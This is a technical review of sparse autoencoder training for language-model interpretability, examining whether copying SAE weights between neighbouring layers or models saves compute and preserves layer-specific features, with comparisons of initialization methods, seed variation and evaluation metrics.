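For 12 layers this is 82.5% at $f = 0.1$ and 46% at $f = 0.5$. But Ghilardi and colleagues did not test copying from an SAE that was itself a copy. In a chain, the last layer's SAE would be eleven copies removed from the one trained from scratch. If each round of fine-tuning leaves a few outdated latents in place, they could accumulate. The later SAEs would also inherit more training, though. At $f = 0.1$, the weights for layer 11 would have been trained on 2.1 billion tokens in total.

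The chain formula may also explain a discrepancy in the paper. The main text reports 42% fewer training steps for forward transfer and 46% fewer for backward transfer, and cites the appendix, but neither number appears there. The alternating schedule could save 46% only if the copies stopped training at 8% of their tokens, before the first checkpoint. If 11 of the 12 layers each skip half their tokens, the saving is 5.5 billion out of 12 billion, or 46%. If 10 layers do, it is 5 billion, or 42%. If the published figures come from this count, they describe a schedule with only one or two layers trained from scratch, which the experiment did not test.

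A safer way to save more than 45% would be to train SAEs from scratch only at layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, and copy each one's weights to both neighbouring layers. Two thirds of the layers would then start from copies, and the saving would be $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-f)$, or 60% at $f = 0.1$. Ghilardi and colleagues ran every transfer in this schedule, and after 100 million tokens the eight copies it needs had an average normalized score of 0.95.

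### The comparison the experiment lacks

All these savings assume that an SAE starting from random weights needs the full billion tokens. Ghilardi and colleagues compared their copies only with finished from-scratch SAEs. They did not report how a from-scratch SAE scored after 100 or 500 million tokens, so we can't tell how much better a copy performed than a from-scratch SAE trained on the same number of tokens.

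The copies also had more total training. At the 500-million-token checkpoint, a copy had received 1.5 billion tokens of training, counting its parent's, while the SAE it was compared with had received 1 billion. That difference could be enough to explain the few scores above 1.

Results from a larger model suggest that a short run from random weights can get quite far. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs from scratch on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B with three token budgets. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, with an average of 32. The table gives the best explained variance (one minus the FVU) that they reached at each budget:

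| Width | 128M tokens | 640M tokens | 1.28B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% |
| 32k | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% |
| 64k | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| 128k | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% |

The second row has the same expansion factor as the Pythia SAEs. In that row, training on only a tenth of the tokens lowers explained variance by two percentage points, and training on half lowers it by about a tenth of a point. Halving every run without any transfer would save 50% of the tokens, twice what the alternating schedule saves when its copies train for half the tokens.

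Warm starts could still be useful despite this result. Explained variance differs from the cross-entropy score, and a two-point change in explained variance may affect the language model a good deal. The model and the SAE design also differ. The widest dictionary lost almost five points at the smallest budget, so a good start has more to recover when SAEs are wide, which is also when training takes the most compute.

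A low learning rate could also have made random starts slower than necessary in the Pythia experiment. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with the same batch size but more than twice the learning rate that Ghilardi and colleagues used for SAEs trained from scratch. The two setups may scale activations differently, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but if a higher rate sped up the random starts, copying weights would save less training.

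A fair test would train two SAEs on each layer, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of a neighbouring layer's SAE. Both would get the same number of new tokens, a complete learning-rate schedule and a matched L0. To support the claim that transfer improves the final result, the test would also need a from-scratch run equal in length to the neighbour's training plus the fine-tuning.

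Koriagin and colleagues mainly studied replay, which trains the SAE many times on a small store of activations while keeping the total number of training tokens fixed. Quality stopped improving once the store was large enough, so they could store 8 to 64 times fewer activations in the 640-million and 1.28-billion-token runs at the two smaller widths. Replay reduces the number of passes through the language model but does not shorten SAE training, so it could be combined with a warm start.

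### Starts that need no trained dictionary

Several groups have instead replaced purely random starting weights with ones drawn from the language model itself. This takes almost no compute and, unlike starting from a neighbour's SAE, doesn't require another SAE to finish training first.

In *Data Point Initialization for Dictionary Models* (2025), Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic start each latent from a real activation. They pick as many random activations as there are latents, subtract the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, and mix each one with a random vector $\mathbf{r}$:

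$$\mathbf{w} = p\,(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) + (1-p)\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The result serves as both the encoder weights and the decoder direction of one latent. They reason that activations are spread unevenly across directions, so latents should start where activations are common. With $p = 0.8$, an SAE of 524,000 latents on a pretrained-only version of Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with about 17% lower L0 and 4% lower squared error. Improving both at once is more convincing than improving either alone. They call this finding preliminary, and they report the quality of the finished SAEs rather than how many tokens the method saves. Still, a neighbour's weights ought to beat this start as well as a random one. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization* describes the method as an option in an open SAE library and comments that no single value of $p$ seems to suit every case.

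An earlier test shows that an early advantage may not last. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, Peigné used artificial data with 256, 512 or 1,024 known features represented in 128 dimensions. Dictionaries initialised with raw data samples had an MMCS with the true features above 0.60 before training, compared with under 0.30 for those initialised with perpendicular directions. But the perpendicular dictionaries were always the first to reach 0.99.

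Peigné's explanation is that rare features seldom appear in a random sample, or are hidden behind common ones, and that recovering them takes up the last part of training. Choosing some of the samples to favour rare features made training up to about 10% faster than with the perpendicular start. These results come from a toy problem, and Peigné calls them odd and inconclusive, but a neighbour's dictionary could have the same weakness. Training could improve quickly on the common features that the two layers share, then slowly on rare or new ones. The difference would hardly show in an average cross-entropy score, because rare features affect few tokens.

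Other recipes use data only to set the biases. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, start with random decoder directions and set the encoder to a scaled-down transpose of the decoder, much as Gao and colleagues do. They then use a sample of activations to set each latent's bias so that roughly 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start of training. Every latent therefore gets some early training, which they think is important for preventing dead latents, although they did not test each part of the recipe separately. The same adjustment might help a copied SAE, because biases copied from the old layer may leave some latents permanently inactive at the new one.

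An SAE can also be initialized from the language model's own weights. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and an SAE's reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions. 菊谷, 北田 and 原 (2026), in *MLPの重みを反映したSparse Autoencoderの初期化手法の提案* (roughly, "A proposed SAE initialization that reflects MLP weights"), therefore use the MLP's output vectors as the initial decoder. They add a negated copy of each vector because neurons, unlike latents, can have negative values. In Gemma 2 2B, an MLP with 9,216 neurons gives an SAE with 18,432 latents. The derivation leaves out everything the residual stream carries over from earlier layers, which may be most of what neighbouring layers share.

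They trained these SAEs on layer 12 for 500 million tokens and report no saving in tokens. Results on eight standard tests were about as good as those of ordinary SAEs. Two ordinary SAEs trained with different random seeds had many latents with no close counterpart in the other, but with the MLP start nearly every latent had a match with a cosine close to 1. Much of that agreement may be left over from the start, because both MLP-start runs began from the same decoder. Similarly, a copied SAE's latents may resemble its neighbour's because the layers share features or because training never moved them.

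### Larger models and released suites

Ghilardi and colleagues expect transfer to help more on larger models, where training takes more compute, but they did not test this. They also kept the sparsity penalty and expansion factor fixed. No replication on a larger model appears to have been published. Their later paper, *Group-SAE*, cites the transfer result but instead shares one SAE among several layers. The closest evidence from other researchers is about transfer between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's reduces training compute by up to 50%.

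Groups that release complete sets of SAEs have had the most to gain from this method, but they don't seem to have adopted it. McDougall and colleagues initialise the decoder of each single-layer Gemma Scope 2 SAE with random directions and the encoder as its transpose. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has 544 separate SAEs, one for each of two settings at every layer of seven models. Its description of training covers dead latents and unusually long activations but not transfer between layers.

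Neither group explains this choice, but scheduling could be one reason. SAEs for all layers can train at the same time from a single pass through the language model, while an SAE that starts from a neighbour's weights has to wait for the neighbour to finish training. On a large cluster, warm-starting may therefore take longer overall even though it saves compute.

McDougall and colleagues do use warm starts elsewhere. They fine-tune their existing SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and they build multi-layer dictionaries out of trained single-layer ones. When they first joined latents from several layers, many represented roughly the same concept. They now go through the layers in order and, for each latent they select, exclude the later-layer latents whose encoder weights best match its decoder direction. In one such dictionary, the decoder directions were still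 fairly close to their starting values at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations to what the larger dictionary needed.

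## Whether a transferred dictionary learns the new layer's own features

The fine-tuned copies for Pythia-160M reconstructed their new layers about as well as SAEs trained from scratch. But a copy of layer 8's dictionary might reconstruct layer 7 well while still mostly describing layer 8, and someone studying layer 7 needs latents for what layer 7 represents. To check this, Ghilardi and colleagues compared each latent in a copy with the latent at the same index in the parent SAE.

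### What fine-tuning left in place

Ghilardi and colleagues inspected latents by hand and found that many still represented what they had in the parent SAE, especially the most interpretable ones. They call this *feature transfer*. For example, they copied the layer 8 SAE to layers 7 and 9, and after fine-tuning, latent 949 still had similar top activations in both copies. This is one latent out of 6,144, and both copies started from the same SAE, so their agreement doesn't show that SAEs trained independently at layers 7 and 9 would have learned the same feature.

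To measure feature transfer across a whole dictionary, they compared each latent in the copy with its parent on three lists of tokens: those that activate it most strongly, those its decoder direction pushes the model towards, and those it pushes the model away from. The score is the percentage of tokens that the copy's lists share with the parent's. If each list had ten tokens and the copy kept eight, six and seven of them, the latent would score 21/30, or 70%.

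The second and third lists depend only on the decoder direction, so they would stay the same if that direction never moved, whatever the new layer contains. The first list is more informative because a latent can keep activating most strongly on the same tokens only if the new layer's activations still distinguish those tokens from others.

Backward copies scored lower than forward copies at every layer except layer 1. This may be because a later layer still carries most of the old content, while at an earlier layer the model has not yet computed some of the parent's features. Latents for those features would have little to respond to and would have to change. If so, copied latents can change when the new layer lacks their original features.

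A second comparison used MMCS to measure how closely each copy's dictionary matched the from-scratch dictionary for the same layer. MMCS fell with depth, which Ghilardi and colleagues interpret as a slight divergence in what the SAEs learned, and it dropped sharply at the end of the model. They advise caution about transfer at the last layer. Their notation doesn't make clear whether the drop occurred in the layer 10 SAE that started from layer 11 or the layer 11 SAE that started from layer 10. Both copies closed more than 97% of the loss gap, so whichever one had the unusually different dictionary still reconstructed its layer well.

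### Circuits and human ratings

Ghilardi and colleagues also tested whether a few latents could account for the model's behaviour on three standard tasks: identifying who receives something in a sentence, completing a year with a later one, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, they estimated every latent's importance by multiplying the gradient of the model's answer by the change in the latent's value between a correct and an incorrect version of the prompt. The most important latents form the circuit $C$.

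Let $m$ be the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. *Faithfulness* is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the gap when only the circuit's latents keep their values and the others are set to their averages, $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap with all latents at their averages, and $m(M)$ is the gap for the full model. If these are 3.3, 0.5 and 4, faithfulness is $2.8/3.5 = 0.8$. *Completeness* uses the same formula but keeps every latent except those in the circuit, so a low value means that the circuit contains what the task needs. If the gap falls to 0.85 without the circuit, completeness is 0.1.

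The paper measured faithfulness with circuits of 123 to 492 latents, which is 2% to 8% of the dictionary, and completeness with circuits of 4 to 100. Averaged over layers, forward and backward copies both did better than the from-scratch SAEs on both measures, and differed little from each other. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the values. They are good evidence that copied latents are useful for these tasks, but a latent inherited from the neighbouring layer can be useful simply because the model still carries the information it detects. The tasks also need only a few well-known features, so a copy that missed hundreds of the new layer's rarer features could do equally well.

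Human annotators rated the interpretability of 32 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, using the tokens that activated each latent most and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. Ghilardi and colleagues found no significant difference in these ratings between forward copies, backward copies and from-scratch SAEs. But if about 80% of latents were interpretable, 32 ratings per SAE could only detect differences of roughly 20 percentage points or more. Pooling the ratings over 11 layers would lower that to about 6 points. Interpretability is also an indirect test of whether an SAE has learned the new layer's features, because a latent that still describes the old layer can be easy to interpret.

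### Shared features or a trapped start

Feature transfer has two possible explanations. Neighbouring layers may share these features, in which case the copied latents were correct from the start and did not need to change. Alternatively, the copied weights may keep training near the old solution, so that old latents use capacity that the new layer's own features would otherwise have had. Ghilardi and colleagues warn that transfer may prevent an SAE from discovering layer-specific features.

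The token-overlap score can't distinguish these readings, since both predict that copies resemble their parents. They differ on other comparisons:

| Comparison at the new layer | Shared features | Trapped start |
|---|---|---|
| Copy against a from-scratch SAE | As similar as two from-scratch SAEs | Less similar |
| Latents that several from-scratch SAEs agree on | Mostly present in the copy | Often missing |
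| Forward copy against backward copy | As similar as two from-scratch SAEs | Each closer to its own parent |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | Little further change | More latents leave their old directions |

Both readings could also be true of different latents. Common features may carry over correctly while the start hides some rare ones.

A transferred SAE could reach a low loss without learning the new layer's own features, because an SAE can lower its loss a lot by making small adjustments to the directions it starts with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU SAE from random weights on Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of the steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most decoder directions had barely moved from their random start.

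This SAE's learning rate was twenty times the one used to fine-tune the Pythia copies, and the two runs had about the same number of steps. By the crude measure of learning rate times number of steps, a copy's weights could move about as far during all of fine-tuning as this SAE's could in the first 5% of its training. The models and the scale of their activations differ, so the comparison is rough. But many copied directions may have stayed where they were because the loss could fall without moving them.

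### How much two from-scratch SAEs differ

The MMCS results are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two from-scratch SAEs for the same layer would match. Ghilardi and colleagues trained only one from-scratch SAE per layer, so they had no such baseline. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this kind of variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that it is large.

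"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two TopK SAEs trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. The paper pairs the latents one-to-one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. It counts a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two seeds shared only 30%.

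Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well, but the second SAE had no similar latent. An SAE trained from scratch can therefore also miss features that another run would find. If a transferred SAE lacks some of the latents in a from-scratch SAE, transfer isn't necessarily the cause.

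In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found similar variation between TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on the residual streams of ten models. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other SAE. Between 44% and 68% of latents were shared. This criterion is looser than the earlier one because it ignores the encoder, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that these SAEs were more stable.

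To see what this means for MMCS, suppose that 42% of latents have a close match with an average cosine of 0.95, and that the best matches for the rest average 0.4. The MMCS is then

$$0.42 \times 0.95 + 0.58 \times 0.4 \approx 0.63.$$

If two from-scratch SAEs had a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.63, a transferred SAE with the same score would be as close to a from-scratch SAE as another from-scratch SAE is. If the two scored 0.9, the transferred SAE's 0.63 would suggest that its initialization had changed the result. In Paulo and Belrose's data, pairing features one-to-one gave nearly the same results as matching each feature to its closest counterpart, so MMCS, which uses closest matches, is a reasonable measure for this control.

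We can't take the baseline for the Pythia copies from these published rates. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell with SAE width and the number of active latents per token, and rose with training time. SAEs with an L1 penalty were also more stable than TopK SAEs. The SAEs in the transfer experiment were narrower, combined JumpReLU with an L1 penalty, and trained on fewer tokens. Training a second SAE from scratch at just three or four layers would establish the baseline.

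In the Pythia-160M tests, agreement between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. If the sharp fall in MMCS was at layer 11, the last layer, some of it may be ordinary variation between seeds. If it was at layer 10, it more likely happened because layer 11's dictionary was a poor starting point. The gradual decline in MMCS across the other layers doesn't match the seed pattern, but that pattern was measured on MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

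A low MMCS can also exaggerate the difference between two dictionaries. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ span the same plane as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, but the MMCS between the two pairs is only 0.71. SAEs may often differ in this way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which latents that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. A copy and an SAE trained from scratch might therefore contain much the same information, divided differently among their latents. That would still be a problem for someone who wants to interpret individual latents, but a different problem from missing features.

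Agreement between independent runs is still useful evidence. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary on artificial data with known directions. Dictionaries that agreed more across seeds also recovered more of the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement is weaker evidence after a warm start, because a copy and its parent would agree to some extent even if the features they agree on were absent from the new layer.

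A good test of transfer would therefore take the latents that two from-scratch SAEs for a layer share, and count how many appear in a third from-scratch SAE and how many in the transferred SAE. If the third SAE had 2,600 of 3,000 shared latents and the transferred SAE had 2,100, we'd have reason to think that the warm start had made the transferred SAE miss about 500. No published test of layer transfer seems to have done this.

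### Whether the start changes the end point

If training always reached the same dictionary, a poor start would only slow training down. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, report a case where this seemed to happen. They generated artificial data from 100 known properties, ten of which were active at a time, and learned a dictionary by sparse coding. This method repeatedly solves for the best sparse values for each input and then updates the dictionary, without a trained encoder.

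One run started from the decoder of a trained TopK SAE and another from random directions. Each run's score was the average correlation between the recovered and true values after the best one-to-one matching. The warm run began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while the random run began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both ended with the same score. Because the score compares each result with the known answer, two high scores mean the dictionaries are also close to each other.

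This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easier case than layer transfer. The SAE used for the warm start had been trained on the same kind of data, so it had no outdated features to remove. The updates also differ from those in SAE training, where the encoder and decoder change together. With 5,000 or more true properties, neither start led to a good dictionary. The result shows that a warm start needn't prevent a method from finding the right answer if it could do so without one.

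In GPT-2, by contrast, Delisle and Tan found that one latent's starting direction could change much of the outcome. About 97% of the activation variance at the layer they studied lies along one direction, the *first principal component*, mainly because a few activations are extremely large. An SAE can reproduce this component with one latent along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. The TopK loss differs little between the two solutions. With random starts, each run used its own set of about 65 such latents, which dominated the list of latents whose removal hurt the model most. Two runs shared only 5.5% of their 50 most important latents.

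In the next experiment, one latent started along the dominant direction and trained freely with the rest. Across ten seeds, the typical number of partly aligned latents fell from 65 to one, and runs now shared 68% of their 50 most important latents. The starting direction therefore had a lasting effect on which latents formed. The dictionary was easier to reproduce but slightly less accurate, with the median FVU outside the dominant direction rising from 0.149 to 0.165.

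Changing the loss worked better. In a separate GPT-2 test with five seeds, adding a small penalty on the size of the latents' values raised the sharing of the top 50 latents across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. This suggests that initialization matters most when the loss does not determine which dictionary is learned. The artificial data had one correct dictionary, while in GPT-2 many sets of latents reproduced the dominant direction about equally well.

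A transferred SAE could inherit its parent's arbitrary choice in such cases. If neighbouring layers have a similar dominant direction, the parent's partly aligned latents would still work at the new layer, so they would look like transferred features even though they came from the parent's random seed. This could happen in Pythia-160M, where about 93% of the variance at the middle layer lies along one direction. JumpReLU SAEs there shared 14.5% of their top 50 latents across seeds, compared with 96.5% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Because the circuit tests select the most important latents, their scores should also be compared across several seeds.

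Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They think the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this. Two SAEs that begin with the same directions can stay aligned where SAEs with different starts would not, so fewer features may persist from layer to layer than those matches suggest.

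Something similar may have happened in Pythia-160M. According to the transfer paper's conclusion, latents with the same index in the forward copy, the backward copy and the from-scratch SAE at a given layer appeared to represent similar concepts. The from-scratch SAE is not the parent of either copy, so copying can't explain this, but a shared random seed could. The conclusion may also be loosely worded, since its example, latent 949, compares a parent with its two copies.

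### Why equal scores are weak evidence

Most evidence for transferred SAEs is that they score as well as SAEs trained from scratch. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much such scores mean by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the encoder weights. A third, the *soft-frozen* version, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is extremely unlikely to be that close to any particular feature.

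Each version was trained on layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

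| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On interpretability, as scored by a language model, the soft-frozen SAE got 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

These results are striking, but the paper's summary slightly overstates the baselines' performance. It compares baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing with the trained SAE's 0.72 on both, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the soft-frozen SAE left 45% more variance unexplained. In the appendix's tests across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained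 variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

Other researchers do not appear to have published a direct reply. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. That seems right, since the fully trained SAEs did learn something the baselines lacked, but it barely showed up in several of the usual tests.

Transferred SAEs have a much better start than these baselines. If an SAE whose directions stay close to random vectors can score this well, one whose directions stay close to the previous layer's trained dictionary should score higher, even if it learned nothing specific to the new layer. We would therefore expect near-equal scores whether or not the transferred SAE learned the new layer's own features.

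Another weakness of interpretability ratings is that a latent can seem meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. The 32 ratings per SAE are therefore weak evidence of whether a copy found the right features.

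A copied SAE and one trained from scratch could also have nearly the same total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and still differ noticeably on most of what the layer represents. When one direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the total FVU. Delisle and Tan found that this approximation held closely in the models they measured. For the middle layer of Pythia-160M the factor is about 15, so a total FVU of 1% would mean that roughly 15% of the remaining variance is unexplained.

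An SAE's scores also level off well before its dictionary stops changing. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's, but just 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference's, but the share of matched latents was still only 29%. Most of the Pythia copies had nearly caught up on the cross-entropy score after 100 million tokens, but their dictionaries may still have been changing substantially.

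## Reuse across models and fine-tuned versions

Work on moving SAEs between models compares a copied SAE with a randomly initialized one given the same amount of training, which the layer-transfer experiments on Pythia-160M never did. It also deals with a harder mismatch, since two models can have activations of different dimensions, in which case the old weights have the wrong shape. The usual solution is to first fit a map between the two sets of activations.

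### Folding a map into an SAE's weights

An *affine map* multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds an offset. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation in the old model, for which we have an SAE, and $\mathbf{y}$ the new model's activation on the same token. We fit one map in each direction:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{P}\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{y} \approx \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{q}.$$

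To use the old SAE on the new model, we could convert $\mathbf{y}$ with the first map, apply the SAE, and convert the reconstruction back with the second. Every step except the activation function $\sigma$ is affine, so, as Chen and colleagues show, the three steps collapse into a single new SAE:

$$\mathbf{e}_i' = \mathbf{P}^\top \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad b_i' = b_i + \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{q}.$$

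Training then resumes from these weights.

For example, suppose the new model swaps the two coordinates of $\mathbf{x}$, doubles them and adds $(1, 0)$. In the old SAE, a latent has encoder weights $(0, 1)$, bias $-0.2$ and decoder direction $(0, 1)$, and the SAE's offset is zero. The formulas give new encoder weights $(0.5, 0)$, bias $-0.7$, decoder direction $(2, 0)$ and offset $(1, 0)$. The old activation $(0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 0)$, and the latent's score is 0.8 in both models.

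The new decoder direction has length 2, while many training programs keep decoder directions at length 1. Halving the direction and doubling that latent's encoder weights and bias leaves a ReLU SAE's output unchanged. A JumpReLU SAE also needs its threshold doubled. In a TopK SAE, rescaling latents by different amounts can change which scores are the largest, so the conversion is no longer exact.

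The maps lose information when they can't invert each other. Pythia-70M has 512 numbers per activation and Pythia-160M has 768, so a map from the larger model to the smaller one discards at least 256 dimensions. Two activations that differ only in those dimensions produce the same value in every latent, and the new decoder directions all lie in a space of at most 512 dimensions. Further training can remove this limit because, for an active latent, the gradient moves the decoder direction along the reconstruction error and the encoder weights along the activation, and both contain the missing dimensions.

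Kim, Mun and Han (2026) ran into this limit in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They map several models into one shared space of 3,072 dimensions and train a single SAE there. When they added a model to the finished space, mapping its activations into the space and back preserved 97% to 98% of the variance for models with at most 3,072 dimensions, but only 73% for OLMo 2 7B, which has 4,096. Because they had rescaled the activations to give all directions roughly equal variance, losing a quarter of the dimensions removed about a quarter of the variance. The loss could be much smaller in raw activations, where a few directions hold most of the variance.

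### From small models to larger ones

Chen and colleagues fitted two maps for each of three pairs of models, one in each direction. They trained both maps together to predict the other model's activations and to return each activation close to its starting point after a round trip. For a chosen layer of the smaller model, they picked the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with that layer's activations.

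Without further training, the transferred SAEs were poor:

| Models | FVU on the small model | FVU on the large model | Increase in loss, small | Increase in loss, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing dimensions partly explain the damage. But the missing dimensions can't explain much of it in the Pythia pair, because sending Pythia-160M's activations down to 512 dimensions and back, with no SAE in between, raised its loss by only 0.15. The maps may preserve information in small components that the old SAE never learned to reconstruct.

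The transferred SAEs did better as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M from both transferred and random weights, and measured how much compute each needed to pass a given threshold of explained variance. At thresholds around 90%, the SAEs that started from transferred weights needed about 30% to 50% less compute. The learning rate stayed constant, so neither run had an advantage from being further through its schedule. They also found a faster start on GPT-2 medium, but did not continue training the transferred SAEs on Gemma.

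This is better evidence for warm starts than the layer experiments, because both runs had to reach the same explained variance. But explained variance measures reconstruction, not whether the two SAEs learned the same features.

The saving accounts for the compute used to fit the maps, but not the compute used to train the small model's SAE or produce the activations. For dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, the paper lists $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations for a full run on Pythia-160M, $0.82 \times 10^{17}$ for the SAE on Pythia-70M, and $0.014 \times 10^{17}$ for the maps. (The SAE figures look several times too low for the stated 4 billion tokens, but the ratio between them is about right.) If the 30% to 50% saving held for a full run, the larger model's SAE would take $0.60 \times 10^{17}$ to $0.84 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Adding the small model's SAE brings the total to between $1.42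 \times 10^{17}$ and $1.66 \times 10^{17}$, more than the $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for training from scratch.

The method is therefore worth using only if the small SAE already exists or somebody wants it anyway. For someone who wants both SAEs, it cuts the total from 2.02 to between 1.42 and 1.66, or by 18% to 30%. A full set of layers doesn't have this problem, because every parent SAE is part of the set.

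The advantage also seems to shrink with more training. Chen and colleagues fitted reconstruction error as a power of compute and found that it fell more slowly from the transferred start, with an exponent of 0.14 against 0.16 on Pythia and 0.10 against 0.15 on GPT-2. They describe the fits as approximate, but the results suggest that transfer speeds up early training rather than producing a better final SAE. For narrow dictionaries, the maps took more compute than they saved. Transferred SAEs also inherited dead latents and ended up with more of them than SAEs trained from scratch. The experiment left out the usual loss term for reviving dead latents, which might have fixed this.

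### Which features transferred badly

To see which latents kept their role, Chen and colleagues multiplied each latent's value by how strongly it promoted the actual next token, and correlated the results between the two models. They also had a language model rewrite sentences to change their meaning but keep their grammar. They called a latent *structural* if it was active on every version of a sentence and *semantic* otherwise. For example, a latent for the token after "and" in a list is structural, and one for geometric concepts is semantic.

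Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents varied more, with some transferring among the best and others among the worst. One likely reason is that structural latents are active more often, so preserving their directions does more to reduce the average squared error that the map minimises.

Rarer features can transfer badly. In a related test, Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a given language and mapped them to Gemma 2 9B. The mapped German direction worked on 83% of prompts, compared with 85% for one computed in the larger model, but the mapped Greek direction worked on only 4%, compared with 87%. Transfer was generally better for languages that were more common in the text. The test used individual directions rather than SAE latents, but with the same kind of map.

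### Between base and fine-tuned models

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so its activations may stay close enough for the base model's SAE to work on them without a map. Researchers tested this in 2024 on the middle layers of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. They trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of each model and swapped them. In Mistral's chat version, the base SAE gave nearly the same next-token loss as the chat SAE, though it used more latents per token. The results for Qwen were similar.

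Transfer failed in two cases. First, the SAEs could not reconstruct the other version's activations with unusually large norms, which occur mostly at the start of a text and at line breaks. The researchers excluded these activations from the main comparison because, although they made up less than 1% of the total, the errors spread through the rest of the computation. Second, the Gemma SAEs did not transfer even with this exclusion. Fine-tuning had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

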